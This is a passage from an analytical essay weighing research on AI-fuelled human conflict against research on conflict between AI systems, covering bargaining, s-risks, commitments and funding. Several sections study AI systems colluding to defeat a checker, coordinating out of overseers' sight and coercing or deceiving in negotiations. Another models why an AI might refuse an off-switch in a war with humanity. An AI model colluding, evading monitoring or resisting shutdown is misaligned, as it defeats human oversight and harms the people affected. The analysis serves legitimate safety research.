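The mathematics shows that an AI system's aggressive strategy can backfire if others' reactions harm the system by more than it directly gains. It doesn't show that this usually happens. In ordinary trade, others' reactions often help. If one firm becomes better at making engines, other firms may start designing cars around its engines.

A system can also bargain well without predicting every reaction. It may only need to recognise that a greedy demand will provoke retaliation, which it could learn from history or game theory. The comparison with financial markets is weaker because a trader needs to know something other traders don't, while two parties can both profit from a deal they both understand perfectly.

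Developers could also train models with partners that adapt. Trivedi and colleagues recommend doing this more, and acknowledge that some researchers already do it, though at the edge of the field. Their argument is therefore mainly about how models are trained, rather than about superintelligence itself. A company that adopted this method only after building a very capable model might still get a cooperative one.

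Another difficulty is that they use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society selects good arrangements and avoids bad ones, which can include competition between individuals. An AI system could be bad at cooperation in this sense and still be very good at avoiding wars with other AI systems. Several of their examples, such as recommendation systems that increase polarisation, involve serious social harm but no failure to reach a deal.

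Competition may not weed out uncooperative AI systems. Trivedi and colleagues point out that competition favours cooperation mainly where a reputation can follow each party, and AI agents may deal with one another anonymously or through shell companies. If they do, the history of successful cooperation among people is a poor guide to whether AI systems will cooperate.

### What language models do in simpler games

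Experiments in which language models share gains or compete for them give mixed results. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the models tested by Akata and colleagues (2025) defected and retaliated without forgiveness in repeated social dilemmas, and failed to coordinate in games that required it.

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, unforgiving retaliation can leave both players worse off. If both cooperate for ten rounds, each loses 10 points. If one player defects by mistake in the third round and neither ever cooperates again, that player loses 16 points and the other loses 19. If the other player had overlooked the mistake, they would have lost 9 and 12 points respectively.

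Language models were better at cooperating with each other in markets, at the expense of customers. When Fish and colleagues (2026) let models set prices in markets with only a few sellers, the models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Lin and colleagues (2025) had models choose how much of several products to sell, and the models ended up dividing the markets among themselves.

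A textbook example shows why dividing markets is more profitable for firms than competing. Two firms can each sell two products at no cost, and the price of each product is 100 minus the quantity on sale. If the firms compete in both markets, the price is about 33 and each firm earns about 2,222 in total. If each takes one market for itself, the price rises to 50 and each earns 2,500. From the firms' point of view, the models solved a bargaining problem, because they found an arrangement that suited both firms and kept to it.

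Tonini and Galke (2025) found that competition between groups of language-model agents could lead to cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Trivedi and colleagues note that this game had fixed rules and partners who could recognise one another, and that theory already predicts cooperation under those conditions.

These results don't show that stronger models bargain better. Trivedi and colleagues argue that if scale were enough to fix the failures, they should shrink as models improve, but that more capable agents instead exploit patterns more aggressively. Their evidence is mainly that agents trained by reinforcement learning keep finding unexpected exploits as they grow, which isn't a comparison of weaker and stronger models in the same negotiation. The war games are closer to such a test, and better reasoning did not prevent escalation in them.

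Results from such games apply best to routine dealings between today's agents, such as setting prices. They apply much less to systems that could read each other's code, make permanent commitments or destroy each other.

### War between AI systems and people

Even if AI systems learned to settle their disputes with each other, they might still fight people. Goldstein considers AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity and have goals that conflict with ours. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. When power is roughly equal, the causes that lead states to war could be unusually strong.

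A shift in power could cause conflict between humanity and AI systems. AI systems improve as developers give them more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and they might eventually improve themselves. Humanity might therefore attack while it still could, or the AI systems might attack first because they expected humanity to do so. As in Powell's account of war, sudden jumps in power would be the most dangerous.

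Some obvious compromises would themselves shift power, such as Goldstein's examples of a right for AI systems to improve themselves and a switch that lets people turn them off. If an AI system and humanity each have an even chance of winning a war over resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, then war is worth 40 to the system on average. The system should therefore accept any deal that reliably gives it more than 40. But if the deal includes an off-switch, people can later take everything back without a fight, so the system has reason to accept only if people can bind themselves not to do this.

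The optimistic argument has a gap when a dispute is between AI systems and people. AI systems might make peace with one another by showing each other their code, but people have no code to show. A government can abandon a treaty that its predecessor signed with an AI system. People might also be unable to tell whether the code a system showed them was the code that governed its behaviour.

Disagreement about who would win may also be hard to avoid, because there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from and the weapons might be unfamiliar. Goldstein also expects many people to be overconfident, because those who regard AI as a docile tool may not realise that there is anyone to bargain with.

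#### Keeping a war limited

If war did break out, the two sides might struggle to limit it. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side chooses total or limited war. The AI side's payoff comes first:

| | Humanity fights a total war | Humanity fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| AI fights a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| AI fights a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but holding back is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Goldstein, following the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that obvious boundaries help states form these expectations. Examples include a coastline, the line between soldiers and civilians, and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. These boundaries work partly because they apply to both sides. Each army spares the other's cities in the hope that the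 other will spare its own.

AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, and biological weapons might not affect them. Their data centres may be in human cities, so people could not attack the centres without killing other people. Neither side would then have an obvious way to show restraint or respond to an attack in kind.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and building AI systems that analyse information more as people do. Humanity could also create symmetry by giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster. Property rights and trade would give both sides more to lose from war. Giving AI systems political rights might extend to them the peace that usually holds between democracies.

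Several of these remedies conflict with each other. Territory, property and political rights would give AI systems reasons to keep the peace, but also more power if they later broke it. Goldstein separately suggests using AI systems with very different designs to make it harder for them to organise against people. But this may also make it harder for them to reach a peace agreement that all of them will keep.

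Better measurement and slower growth have fewer such drawbacks, because they would reduce the danger whether or not the systems had peaceful goals. But slower growth would require developers to restrain themselves first, which brings back the problem of human developers racing each other.

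## How the two dangers compare in likelihood, scale and moral weight

Two people who agree on every fact about war games, races and bargaining could still disagree about which research to fund first if one thinks nothing is worse than human extinction and the other thinks a future full of suffering would be far worse. Clifton and colleagues, however, expect most disagreements about the value of research on AI conflict to be about quantities: how likely and how large the conflicts would be, how much depends on alignment, and how well particular projects would work. Even rough estimates can show which of these quantities matter most.

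### The worst outcomes

Great powers have fought each other about twice per century over the past 500 years, according to *Great power conflict* by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war in 80 years is about 80%. The peace since 1945 may have been luck, or something may have changed, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, drawing partly on forecasts from 2023.

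Very few wars come close to killing everyone. In a statistical model of wars since 1816, each war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of causing extinction, or about 1.5% over 50 wars. 80,000 Hours considers this too high, because an extinction-level war would be more than 100 times as large as the Second World War. It estimates the chance this century at between 0.025% and 1%. War and rivalry could also do harm indirectly by leading someone to release an AI system that nobody can control.

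The danger of AI worsening human conflict is already here. States use AI in wars and companies race to build it, so researchers can study real cases. Conflict between powerful AI systems is still a prediction.

In the worst outcome of a conflict between AI systems, the systems would carry out threats that caused vast suffering. 80,000 Hours' *'S-risks'* guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, and DiGiovanni says the same of the worst s-risks. Few agents want suffering for its own sake, and nothing on this scale has ever happened. But better technology would let anyone with a reason to cause suffering cause more of it. DiGiovanni's main precedent is factory farming, which by 2020 was killing about 70 billion land animals a year. That suffering is a side effect of producing food, so it supports concern about s-risks in general more than concern about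 threats between AI systems.

### An illustrative comparison

The value of research on a danger is roughly the chance of the danger, multiplied by how bad it would be, multiplied by the share of it that the research could remove. Suppose a good future is worth 10,000 points. All the figures below are illustrative:

| | Human conflict | AI conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Extinction | Vast suffering |
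| Chance | 2% | 0.1% |
| Points lost if it happens | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share research could remove | 1% | 5% |
| Expected points saved | 2 | 1 |

The 2% combines two ways for people to cause extinction. There is a 0.5% chance that a war kills everyone, which is within the range 80,000 Hours gives. There is also a 3% chance that rivalry leads someone to give an AI system enough power to kill everyone if it is misaligned. The chance that it is misaligned is 50%, so this adds 1.5%.

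The 0.1% is the product of a 50% chance that several powerful AI systems coexist and a 0.2% chance that conflict between them then causes vast suffering. This outcome is twice as bad as extinction because it destroys the good future and also adds suffering as bad as that future would have been good.

The share of each danger that research could remove is estimated for the same amount of extra effort, such as 100 researchers working for ten years. The share is lower for human conflict because many people already work on that problem. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates that 13,000 people in the US government, think tanks and universities work on the most relevant parts of it. Fewer than 50 people worked explicitly on s-risks in 2022, and 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* more recently put the number working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. 80,000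 Hours also guesses that reducing the chance of great-power conflict is at least ten times as hard as reducing a specific risk, such as a biotech catastrophe, by the same amount. However, few of the 13,000 are likely to be building AI tools for negotiators, so 1% may be too low for that kind of research.

On these figures, research on human conflict does twice as much good as research on conflict between AI systems. But a change in one figure can easily reverse this result, and that matters more than the result itself.

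### The weight of suffering

If suffering counts *w* times as much as an equal amount of happiness, the worst outcome of AI conflict is a loss of 10,000 + 10,000*w* points, so research on AI conflict saves 0.5 × (1 + *w*) points. This is more than research on human conflict saves when *w* is above 3.

Some of the suffering-focused views that DiGiovanni describes give suffering a high weight. Others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, which in effect makes *w* infinite. On these views, research on AI conflict comes first if it prevents more of this suffering, however small the amount.

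On a third kind of view, called the Asymmetry, creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Extinction is then bad only because of what it takes from people who already exist. If the good future would have contained a million times as many people, that loss is about 0.01 points instead of 10,000. Research on AI conflict still saves half a point, so it comes first even if suffering and happiness count equally.

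*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2021) reports studies with 4,374 participants, who on average gave more weight to suffering than to happiness. This suggests that many people would choose a *w* above 1, though not necessarily above 3, but a survey can't show which weight is right.

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* combines this weight with the amount of suffering someone expects in the future for each unit of happiness. Even a good future may contain some suffering. If it contains one unit for every ten of happiness, then at a weight of 3 the loss from extinction is only 7,000 points, and the ranking reverses at a weight of about 2.3. At a weight above 10, this future would be worse than no future.

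Someone who reached that conclusion would still have reason not to work against humanity's survival. DiGiovanni notes that if one group lobbies for space exploration and another lobbies against it, they may cancel each other out, and both could do better by compromising.

Executed threats could also matter greatly to people who care mainly about creating a good future. *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that threats could destroy most of the future's value even if they used few resources. Suppose people devote 99% of resources to good things, while threats use 1% to create things that are 50 times as bad as the good things are good. The total value is then 99 − 50 = 49, about half of what it could have been. If threats use 2%, the total is 98 − 100 = −2. Even threats that nobody carries out could let extortionists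 take resources from people who would have used them well.

#### When people are unsure which view is right

DiGiovanni argues that moral uncertainty favours reducing s-risks, because most views agree that severe suffering is bad but disagree about what is good. But it is hard to average across moral views. Suppose someone thinks there is a 75% chance that the right weight is 1 and a 25% chance that it is 13. The average weight is 4, which puts research on AI conflict ahead, 2.5 points to 2.

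This calculation holds the value of happiness fixed across both views and lets the badness of suffering vary. If we instead hold the badness of suffering fixed, happiness is worth 1 on one view and 1/13 on the other, or about 0.77 on average. Research on human conflict then leads by 1.5 points to 0.9. Neither moral view determines which value to hold fixed.

Another response to uncertainty is to keep humanity alive so that later generations can work out what matters. DiGiovanni replies that humanity would probably also have lost control in futures with s-risks, so the argument also supports preventing s-risks.

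### People alive now

On a view centred on people alive today, a war that killed 800 million people would be a tenth as bad as one that killed all eight billion. 80,000 Hours thinks the smaller war is about three times as likely, so its expected death toll is 30% as high. Someone who counts trillions of future people might instead treat the smaller war mainly as a possible cause of something worse. On the first view, threats to create new minds that suffer would matter little, but threats to make living people suffer would still matter.

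This view can make a race look less reckless. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose living people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would either give them 1,000 years or kill them at once. Then building it immediately is better than never building it if the risk of death is below 96%. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, points out that in some of Bostrom's cases the best choice is to launch immediately even at a 95% risk.

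But developers can usually delay launching superintelligence rather than choose between launching now and never. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. If launching today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, then waiting a year would let more of the people alive today benefit if it reduced the risk below about 19.4%. A race that prevented such a delay would be bad even for people alive now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not cover when to launch if the aim is to minimise existential risk.

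### One dominant AI or several

The value of research on AI conflict depends on how likely it is that several powerful AI systems will coexist. In the original comparison, this research saves one point if the chance is 50% and 0.2 points if it is 10%. Even at 100%, it would save two points, only matching research on human conflict. For someone who gives suffering five times as much weight as happiness, research on AI conflict saves three points at 50%, and it saves more than research on human conflict as long as the chance is above a third.

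Clifton suggests that rapid jumps in AI capability would make a single dominant actor more likely. But Critch and Krueger predict in their multiplicity thesis that many people will want their own AI systems, which would make a single dominant actor less likely.

A single dominant AI would remove most of the danger of conflict between AI systems, but others might fight to stop it from becoming dominant. Clifton and colleagues also mention possible wars between civilisations. Other s-risks would remain. For example, 80,000 Hours imagines a dictatorship that uses new technology to stay in power forever and might settle space.

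Several powerful parties could also achieve things that a single one might not. In an example from Forethought, some people want a fairly ordinary utopia and others want to create as much well-being as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second the other galaxies within reach, so each would get nearly everything it wanted. Threats could destroy these gains, and Forethought thinks some parties might not accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. A lower chance that several AI systems coexist therefore makes research on conflict between them less valuable, but does not necessarily make the future better.

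This chance may also be linked to the human danger. If states race to control a single dominant AI, the chance of coexistence might fall to 30%, while the 3% chance of a reckless handover of power might rise to 5%. Research on human conflict would then save three points, and research on AI conflict would save 0.6.

### Whether alignment succeeds

Successful alignment would remove much of the danger from a reckless AI race, although people could still destroy themselves in a war. It would not prevent conflict between AI systems, because aligned systems can take on the disputes of the principals they act for.

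The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that misaligned systems may have no motive to use the bargaining methods that researchers develop. But systems strongly motivated to reach agreement may work out good methods themselves. Research on bargaining should therefore help most with systems that aim to reach agreement but might make a serious mistake before they work out good methods.

Suppose that research could remove 8% of the danger from AI conflict if alignment succeeds and 2% if it fails. If success and failure are equally likely, the average is 5%, as in the original comparison. If the chance of success is 90%, research on AI conflict saves about 1.5 points and research on human conflict saves 0.8. Research on AI conflict saves more whenever the chance of success is above about 74%.

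This assumes that aligned systems are as likely as misaligned ones to end up in a conflict that causes vast suffering. But a threat to cause suffering works only against a target that cares about suffering, and an aligned system would rarely make one if its principal cared too. The most dangerous pair may therefore be one aligned system and one misaligned system. If each has an independent chance *a* of being aligned, the chance of such a pair is 2*a*(1 − *a*), which is 50% when *a* is 50% and 18% when *a* is 90%. If only mixed pairs are dangerous, and research still removes 5% of the danger, research on human conflict stays ahead whatever *a* is.

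DiGiovanni adds that progress on alignment could cause some s-risks. An AI system that cared about sentient minds but misunderstood happiness might create huge numbers of suffering minds. Better control over AI could also help a cruel dictator. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks and considers research on cooperation arguably safer.

### Small chances of enormous harm

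An expected-value calculation can make any outcome the top priority, however unlikely, if someone claims it is bad enough. For example, if vast suffering were a billion times as bad as extinction, research on AI conflict would come first even if the chance of that suffering were one in a billion. An even more extreme scenario could then replace it as the top priority. Estimates of such small chances are also unreliable. Someone who guesses 0.1% could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and if the true chance were 0.001%, research on AI conflict would save only 0.01 points in the original comparison.

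Supporters can reply that their case doesn't depend on such extreme figures. A 0.1% chance is higher than the low end of the 80,000 Hours range for an extinction-level war, and people routinely buy insurance against less likely events. The objection also applies to arguments for preventing extinction that rely on enormous numbers of future people. But it weakens the case for research on AI conflict more than the case for research on human conflict, because a great-power war is fairly likely and would be terrible for people alive now.

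Another difficulty is that nobody may know which actions would make vast suffering less likely. DiGiovanni replies that AI might soon lock in goals or institutions that last for a very long time, so researchers may only need to make the worst of these less likely, without predicting the distant future in detail. They would still need to recognise the worst ones. People who try to prevent wars face a similar problem. According to 80,000 Hours, experts disagree about when deterrence works and whether economic ties make countries more peaceful.

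People who worry about s-risks object that if researchers always work on the most likely catastrophe, nobody will work on the worst one. DiGiovanni argues that most expected future suffering may come from a few extreme outcomes. If so, avoiding those outcomes would prevent more suffering than improving a typical future.

Other work may already reduce s-risks. *Conflicting effects of existential risk mitigation* suggests that projects building trust and coordination between organisations may reduce both extinction risk and s-risks. But general work on trust won't show whether a particular kind of training makes AI systems spiteful. In 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that very few people outside it were doing technical work to prevent misalignment that could lead to vast suffering.

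Some researchers may do more good by working on the danger with the lower score, because the first researchers in a small field can usually achieve more than those who join later. Suppose that the first 100 extra researchers on AI conflict could remove 5% of the danger and the next 100 only 1%. For someone who gives suffering five times as much weight as happiness, the first group would lower the danger's score by 3 points and the second by 0.6. The second group would do more good by working on human conflict, where it could lower the score by 2 points.

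## Where the two programmes support or undermine each other

Some projects would reduce both dangers, so researchers do not always have to choose between them. Other projects reduce one danger but increase the other, or give people and AI systems abilities they can use for coercion as well as cooperation.

### Work that serves both

Arms inspectors and bargaining AI systems both need to establish specific facts without exposing other information. In its 2026 call for research proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences asks for zero-knowledge methods, which let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists related tools, such as cryptographic signatures that prove how a developer trained a model, and ways to compute with encrypted data.

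Credible disclosure could have prevented war in the earlier dispute between two states that might each be strong or weak. Without it, no settlement could always keep the peace, because a weak state could pretend to be strong. Suppose a strong state can prove its strength, and war takes 10 from each side. A strong state beats a weak one 80% of the time, so it will accept 70 and the weak state will accept 10. If the two are evenly matched, each will accept 40. The demands total 80 in every case, so the 100 to be divided is enough to satisfy both. A strong state has a reason to offer proof, because its rival would otherwise assume it was weak.

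Cryptography can prove facts about computations, such as which program a system is running, but not how well an army would fight. Cryptographic disclosure may therefore help governments later than it helps AI systems that bargain with each other.

Reputation systems for AI agents are also a goal of both programmes. One question in the 2026 call is how identities should work when owners can copy, modify or merge their agents. But a reputation can also make threats more effective. In Clifton's threat game, a threatener loses 2 points by carrying out a threat and gains 5 when a threat succeeds, so punishing one target brings a net gain of 3 if it frightens one later target into giving in. If other agents respond by refusing to trade with the threatener, and it loses more than 3 points as a result, it ends up worse off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that building a reputation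 for carrying out threats will often be a poor strategy for this reason.

Better tests would help both programmes too, because developers have mostly tested AI systems alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which 15 language models managed a shared fishery, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time, though those models are now old. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation, paid for a 2023 contest in which 117 teams submitted agents that had to work with unfamiliar partners. Schmidt Sciences treats the shortage of realistic test environments as the first major bottleneck, since nobody can compare the other remedies without such environments.

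### Commitments that also carry threats

A tool that makes promises believable usually makes threats believable too. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more believable to UK Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, but kept the final decision. In another, a computer would launch the weapon automatically.

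All three experiments produced some evidence that the automated threat was more credible or effective, though the results were inconsistent. The threat also had a drawback for the side making it, because it made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than a vague warning did.

Respondents also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz note that doubt about this could weaken such a threat. Both programmes want better verification to help keep agreements, but it would also remove this doubt, and so could help a state blackmail its neighbours.

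The Soviet Union built something similar, known as Dead Hand, during the Cold War. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* presents it as a commitment that left little chance to stop a launch, but Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as only partly automated. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an official in a bunker, who could still decide not to launch.

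#### Measuring coercion

The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, 639,830 Swedish kronor (around $65,000) for a project in 2025 and 2026 on measuring the coercive capabilities of AI systems. According to the grant description, these capabilities could do large-scale harm, but some of them, such as making commitments more credible, are also essential for cooperation. Hatz's group studies how AI affects the risk of nuclear conflict and how it could help verify disarmament, according to Uppsala University's *International AI Governance*. The project is therefore relevant to threats between states as well as between AI systems.

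Hatz also co-wrote a first attempt at such measurements, *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents tools for harming another agent and instructed them to get their way by coercion. The models varied greatly in their willingness to do so. Two Claude models made threats in only 21 of 4,461 runs, while some other models made threats in nearly every run of some tests. This suggests that developers can train models to avoid threats, but a government that wanted a coercive agent could choose a different model.

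#### Promises without threats

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes "differential progress" as a remedy. It wants to fund research that advances cooperative abilities faster than abilities that also serve deception or coercion. It counts an ability as cooperative if it makes people better off overall in a wide range of situations.

One way to support cooperative commitments without supporting extortion is to build mechanisms that bind nobody until both sides agree. Such a mechanism can hold two states to a treaty, including penalties for breaking it, but it can't support extortion, because no target would agree to be threatened. The 2026 call asks for research on mutually conditional commitments and on ways to limit and revoke what an agent can commit to. However, a target could not use the same mechanism to bind itself to refusing threats, since the threatener would never agree. People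 who want to make threats could also commit to them by other means, such as an automated weapon.

Another approach is to give up the means of doing harm. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to crush them. It distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which would make such an attack difficult or impossible. An automated launch system makes a threat credible by removing the option of holding back. A foreclosure guarantee makes a promise credible in a similar way, but it removes the option of attacking, so it is much harder to turn into a threat. However, the state that offers one has to accept a real loss of power.

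*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends keeping people in control of high-stakes decisions, but notes that some commitments are credible only if nobody can intervene. If a person can stop an AI system from retaliating by mistake, they can also stop it from making a concession it promised, which makes the promise less credible.

The two rationales can lead to different verdicts on the same tool. Someone worried mainly about wars between states might accept a tool that someone worried mainly about catastrophic threats would reject. In the earlier example of a rearming state, a binding promise would have saved the two sides 20 points. In the threat game with targets of both kinds, a binding threat destroys 8.4 points on average. If points in the two examples are comparable, a tool that makes both possible does more good than harm as long as it leads to no more than two threats for each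 war it prevents. But if the target of a failed threat loses 100 points instead of 10, each threat destroys 71.4 points on average, which is more than three binding promises would save.

### AI systems that cooperate against people

Cooperation between AI systems can also harm people outside the group. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices automatically. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that profit margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned to collude at drivers' expense.

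Collusion between AI systems is more dangerous when developers rely on them to check each other. Suppose one system puts a harmful flaw in 1% of the programs it writes, and another system catches 90% of those flaws. One program in 1,000 then reaches users with a flaw. If the checker colludes with the writer and lets every flaw through, one in 100 does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had coordinated with one another.

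In their 2022 post, Hendrycks and a co-author proposed that research on cooperation should avoid "collusion externalities", side effects that make agents better at colluding. A researcher would test for these by asking whether a conspiracy could use the same ability. A disposition to help strangers passes this test, as described earlier, and so does honesty, because conspirators usually depend on secrecy and lies.

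Some ideas from research on AI conflict do worse on this test. In program equilibrium, the simplest program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it excludes everyone else by design. Another idea in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is that two very similar agents might cooperate even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each expects the other to reason as it does. This could prevent conflict between two copies of the same model, but it could also let them collude without sending messages that an overseer could intercept. People would be excluded from this cooperation because they don't reason in the same way.

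The test is harder to apply to general skills. An agent that understands others well can use that skill to find a fair compromise or to pick a reliable accomplice. Avoiding research on cooperation would not prevent collusion, since the German pricing programs colluded without it, just by pursuing profit. The objection listed in the 2022 post, that cooperation is too closely linked to collusion to be worth pursuing at all, therefore goes too far.

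Researchers have proposed few ways to prevent collusion directly, and most apply to narrow economic settings. For example, a market can require prices to move in larger steps, which makes collusion harder. Overseers could also reword the messages agents send each other to destroy any hidden code while keeping the meaning. This may not be reliable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that watermarks, a similar kind of hidden signal, survive rewording surprisingly well.

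How much collusion to risk for the sake of peace depends partly on how much weight someone gives to suffering. Suppose that making AI systems better at cooperating with each other lowers the chance of vast suffering by 0.05 percentage points but raises the chance that they jointly drive humanity extinct by 0.2 percentage points. On the scale used earlier, where extinction costs 10,000 points, this is a net loss of 10 points for someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally, but a net gain of 10 points for someone who gives suffering five times as much weight. The percentages are invented, but they show why supporters of the two rationales could disagree about collusion even if they agreed on the facts.

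### AI that makes one side harder to deal with

An AI system that pushes hard for its principal can leave both sides with nothing. In one of the tests by Smith and colleagues, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The agent under study scored 1 for the slot its user preferred, 0.5 for an acceptable slot, and 0 for a costly slot or no meeting. When its instructions were to negotiate fairly, it won the preferred slot in 2.7% of runs. Other instructions gave these results:

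| Instruction | Won the preferred slot | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |

The coercion runs had a shorter time limit, which may have increased the share without a meeting. Many talks failed because the other agent, most often Claude Sonnet 4.6, offered a compromise and the agent under study held out for more. An agent offered a compromise worth 0.5 should hold out only if it thinks the other side is more than 50% likely to give way.

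Users gained about 0.54 points on average from coercion, only slightly more than the 0.5 they would have gained from an agent that always settled on an acceptable slot. They gained at least 0.70 from deception. Users who saw these averages would have little reason to want a coercive agent but a strong reason to want a dishonest one.

The test can't show how AI would affect disputes between governments, because the stakes of a meeting are much lower and the agents were following instructions to push hard. It does show how easily an agent can pass up a deal that would suit both sides. A private forecasting tool had a similar effect in an earlier example. Research that makes AI systems better bargainers could therefore work against the aim of making human disputes easier to settle.

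One remedy is to judge negotiating agents by what both sides get. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave researchers at the University of Michigan $347,424 to develop measures of cooperation based on outcomes. Developers could also train agents with a wider range of partners, including some that walk away rather than concede. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that a negotiator trained with too few kinds of partner could become catastrophically overconfident.

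Another remedy is to build tools for professional negotiators. A Harvard project with a $213,707 grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation is developing AI support for negotiators in humanitarian crises and plans to test it with them. These projects may show developers how to build agents that settle more often, but they give a government no reason to choose such an agent if it thinks a more aggressive one would win.

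### Which rationale the money follows

The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit. In a statement on the foundation's website, the funder described its purpose as improving "the quality of life of future generations". The statement mentions neither war nor s-risks. According to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, the funder took the name Polaris Ventures in 2022, and it is now Macroscopic Ventures.

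EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists existential risks from conflict among the funder's main concerns and gives cooperative AI as an example of how to reduce them. The funder gave around $30 million in grants in 2025 across all its areas, and it has previously funded the Center on Long-Term Risk. Clifton, who wrote the Center's 2020 agenda, makes grants for Macroscopic Ventures and is a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Dafoe, whose work helped to define the wider field, is also a trustee. The Foundation's early money therefore came from a funder close to the AI-conflict rationale, but its stated mission is to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for everyone's benefit.

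Its grants have been correspondingly broad. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, the first major grant was $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that develops game theory for advanced AI agents. The funder added another $3 million. The laboratory's aims include avoiding catastrophic cooperation failures between AI systems.

Of the 17 grants that the Foundation had described by July 2025, only one has a description that mentions international peace and security. The Foundation gave the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute 373,000 kronor (around $40,000) to study the risks from interactions between AI agents and raise awareness among diplomats. It also gave £74,344 to a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk who studies how training makes AI systems acquire goals such as spite. None of the descriptions mentions s-risks. Most of the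 projects concern general questions about how agents learn, negotiate or understand each other.

#### A report that draws on both

The Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in 2025, whose 44 authors include Clifton and Oesterheld. The report distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and describes seven factors that can cause them, such as unequal information, unreliable commitments and competition that selects for aggressive agents. It covers military escalation and arms races, as the human-conflict rationale would suggest, as well as extortion and commitment races between AI systems.

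The report leaves out dangers, including misalignment, that a single AI system could cause in much the same way, and it says little about the benefits of having many agents. War is one of its main examples of conflict, but its overview of risks does not include s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale. A reader could accept all its recommendations without having any view about s-risks.

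#### The 2026 funding call

The largest recent sum came in June 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for researchers worldwide. The partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google.org. Their call covers AI agents that different people or organisations deploy, and has four clusters:

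- Test environments in which many advanced agents interact over long periods, with realistic tools and money at stake.
- The science of agent networks, including how groups of agents fail and whether they develop goals or abilities that no member has alone.
- Infrastructure for identity, verification, reputation and commitments, mainly by strengthening systems that people already use.
- Oversight and control, including ways to detect collusion, trace a failure to its source and stop unsafe behaviour.

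These clusters include nearly all the work that serves both programmes. In its call, Schmidt Sciences cites Clifton's 2020 agenda and asks for defences against threats, but it names neither s-risks nor war between states in its description of the research. A project on credible commitments would fit the call easily, and one on how training produces spite probably would too. Applicants would have to present a project on checking military AI as general work on verification.

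According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, grants run for one or two years and go up to $1 million, so the total funding would cover about ten of the largest projects. Applicants must show that commercial companies are unlikely to solve the problem themselves. The call excludes research meant to advocate particular policies or laws, which makes it a poor source of money for people who want to turn technical findings into a treaty.

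#### The Singapore Consensus

Government-backed research priorities are broader still. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results of a meeting that Singapore organised in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The document does not provide funding, but one of its purposes is to guide funders.

Its four areas are assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and making society more resilient. For groups of agents, it recommends adversarial testing, monitoring for coordinated misuse, and ways to identify each agent. A companion report makes "multi-agent stability" one of ten principles for managing AI agents, and describes practices for multi-agent systems as less mature than some others. The executive summary does not mention s-risks or war between states, and gives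 more attention to cyberattacks, open models and AI that resists oversight.

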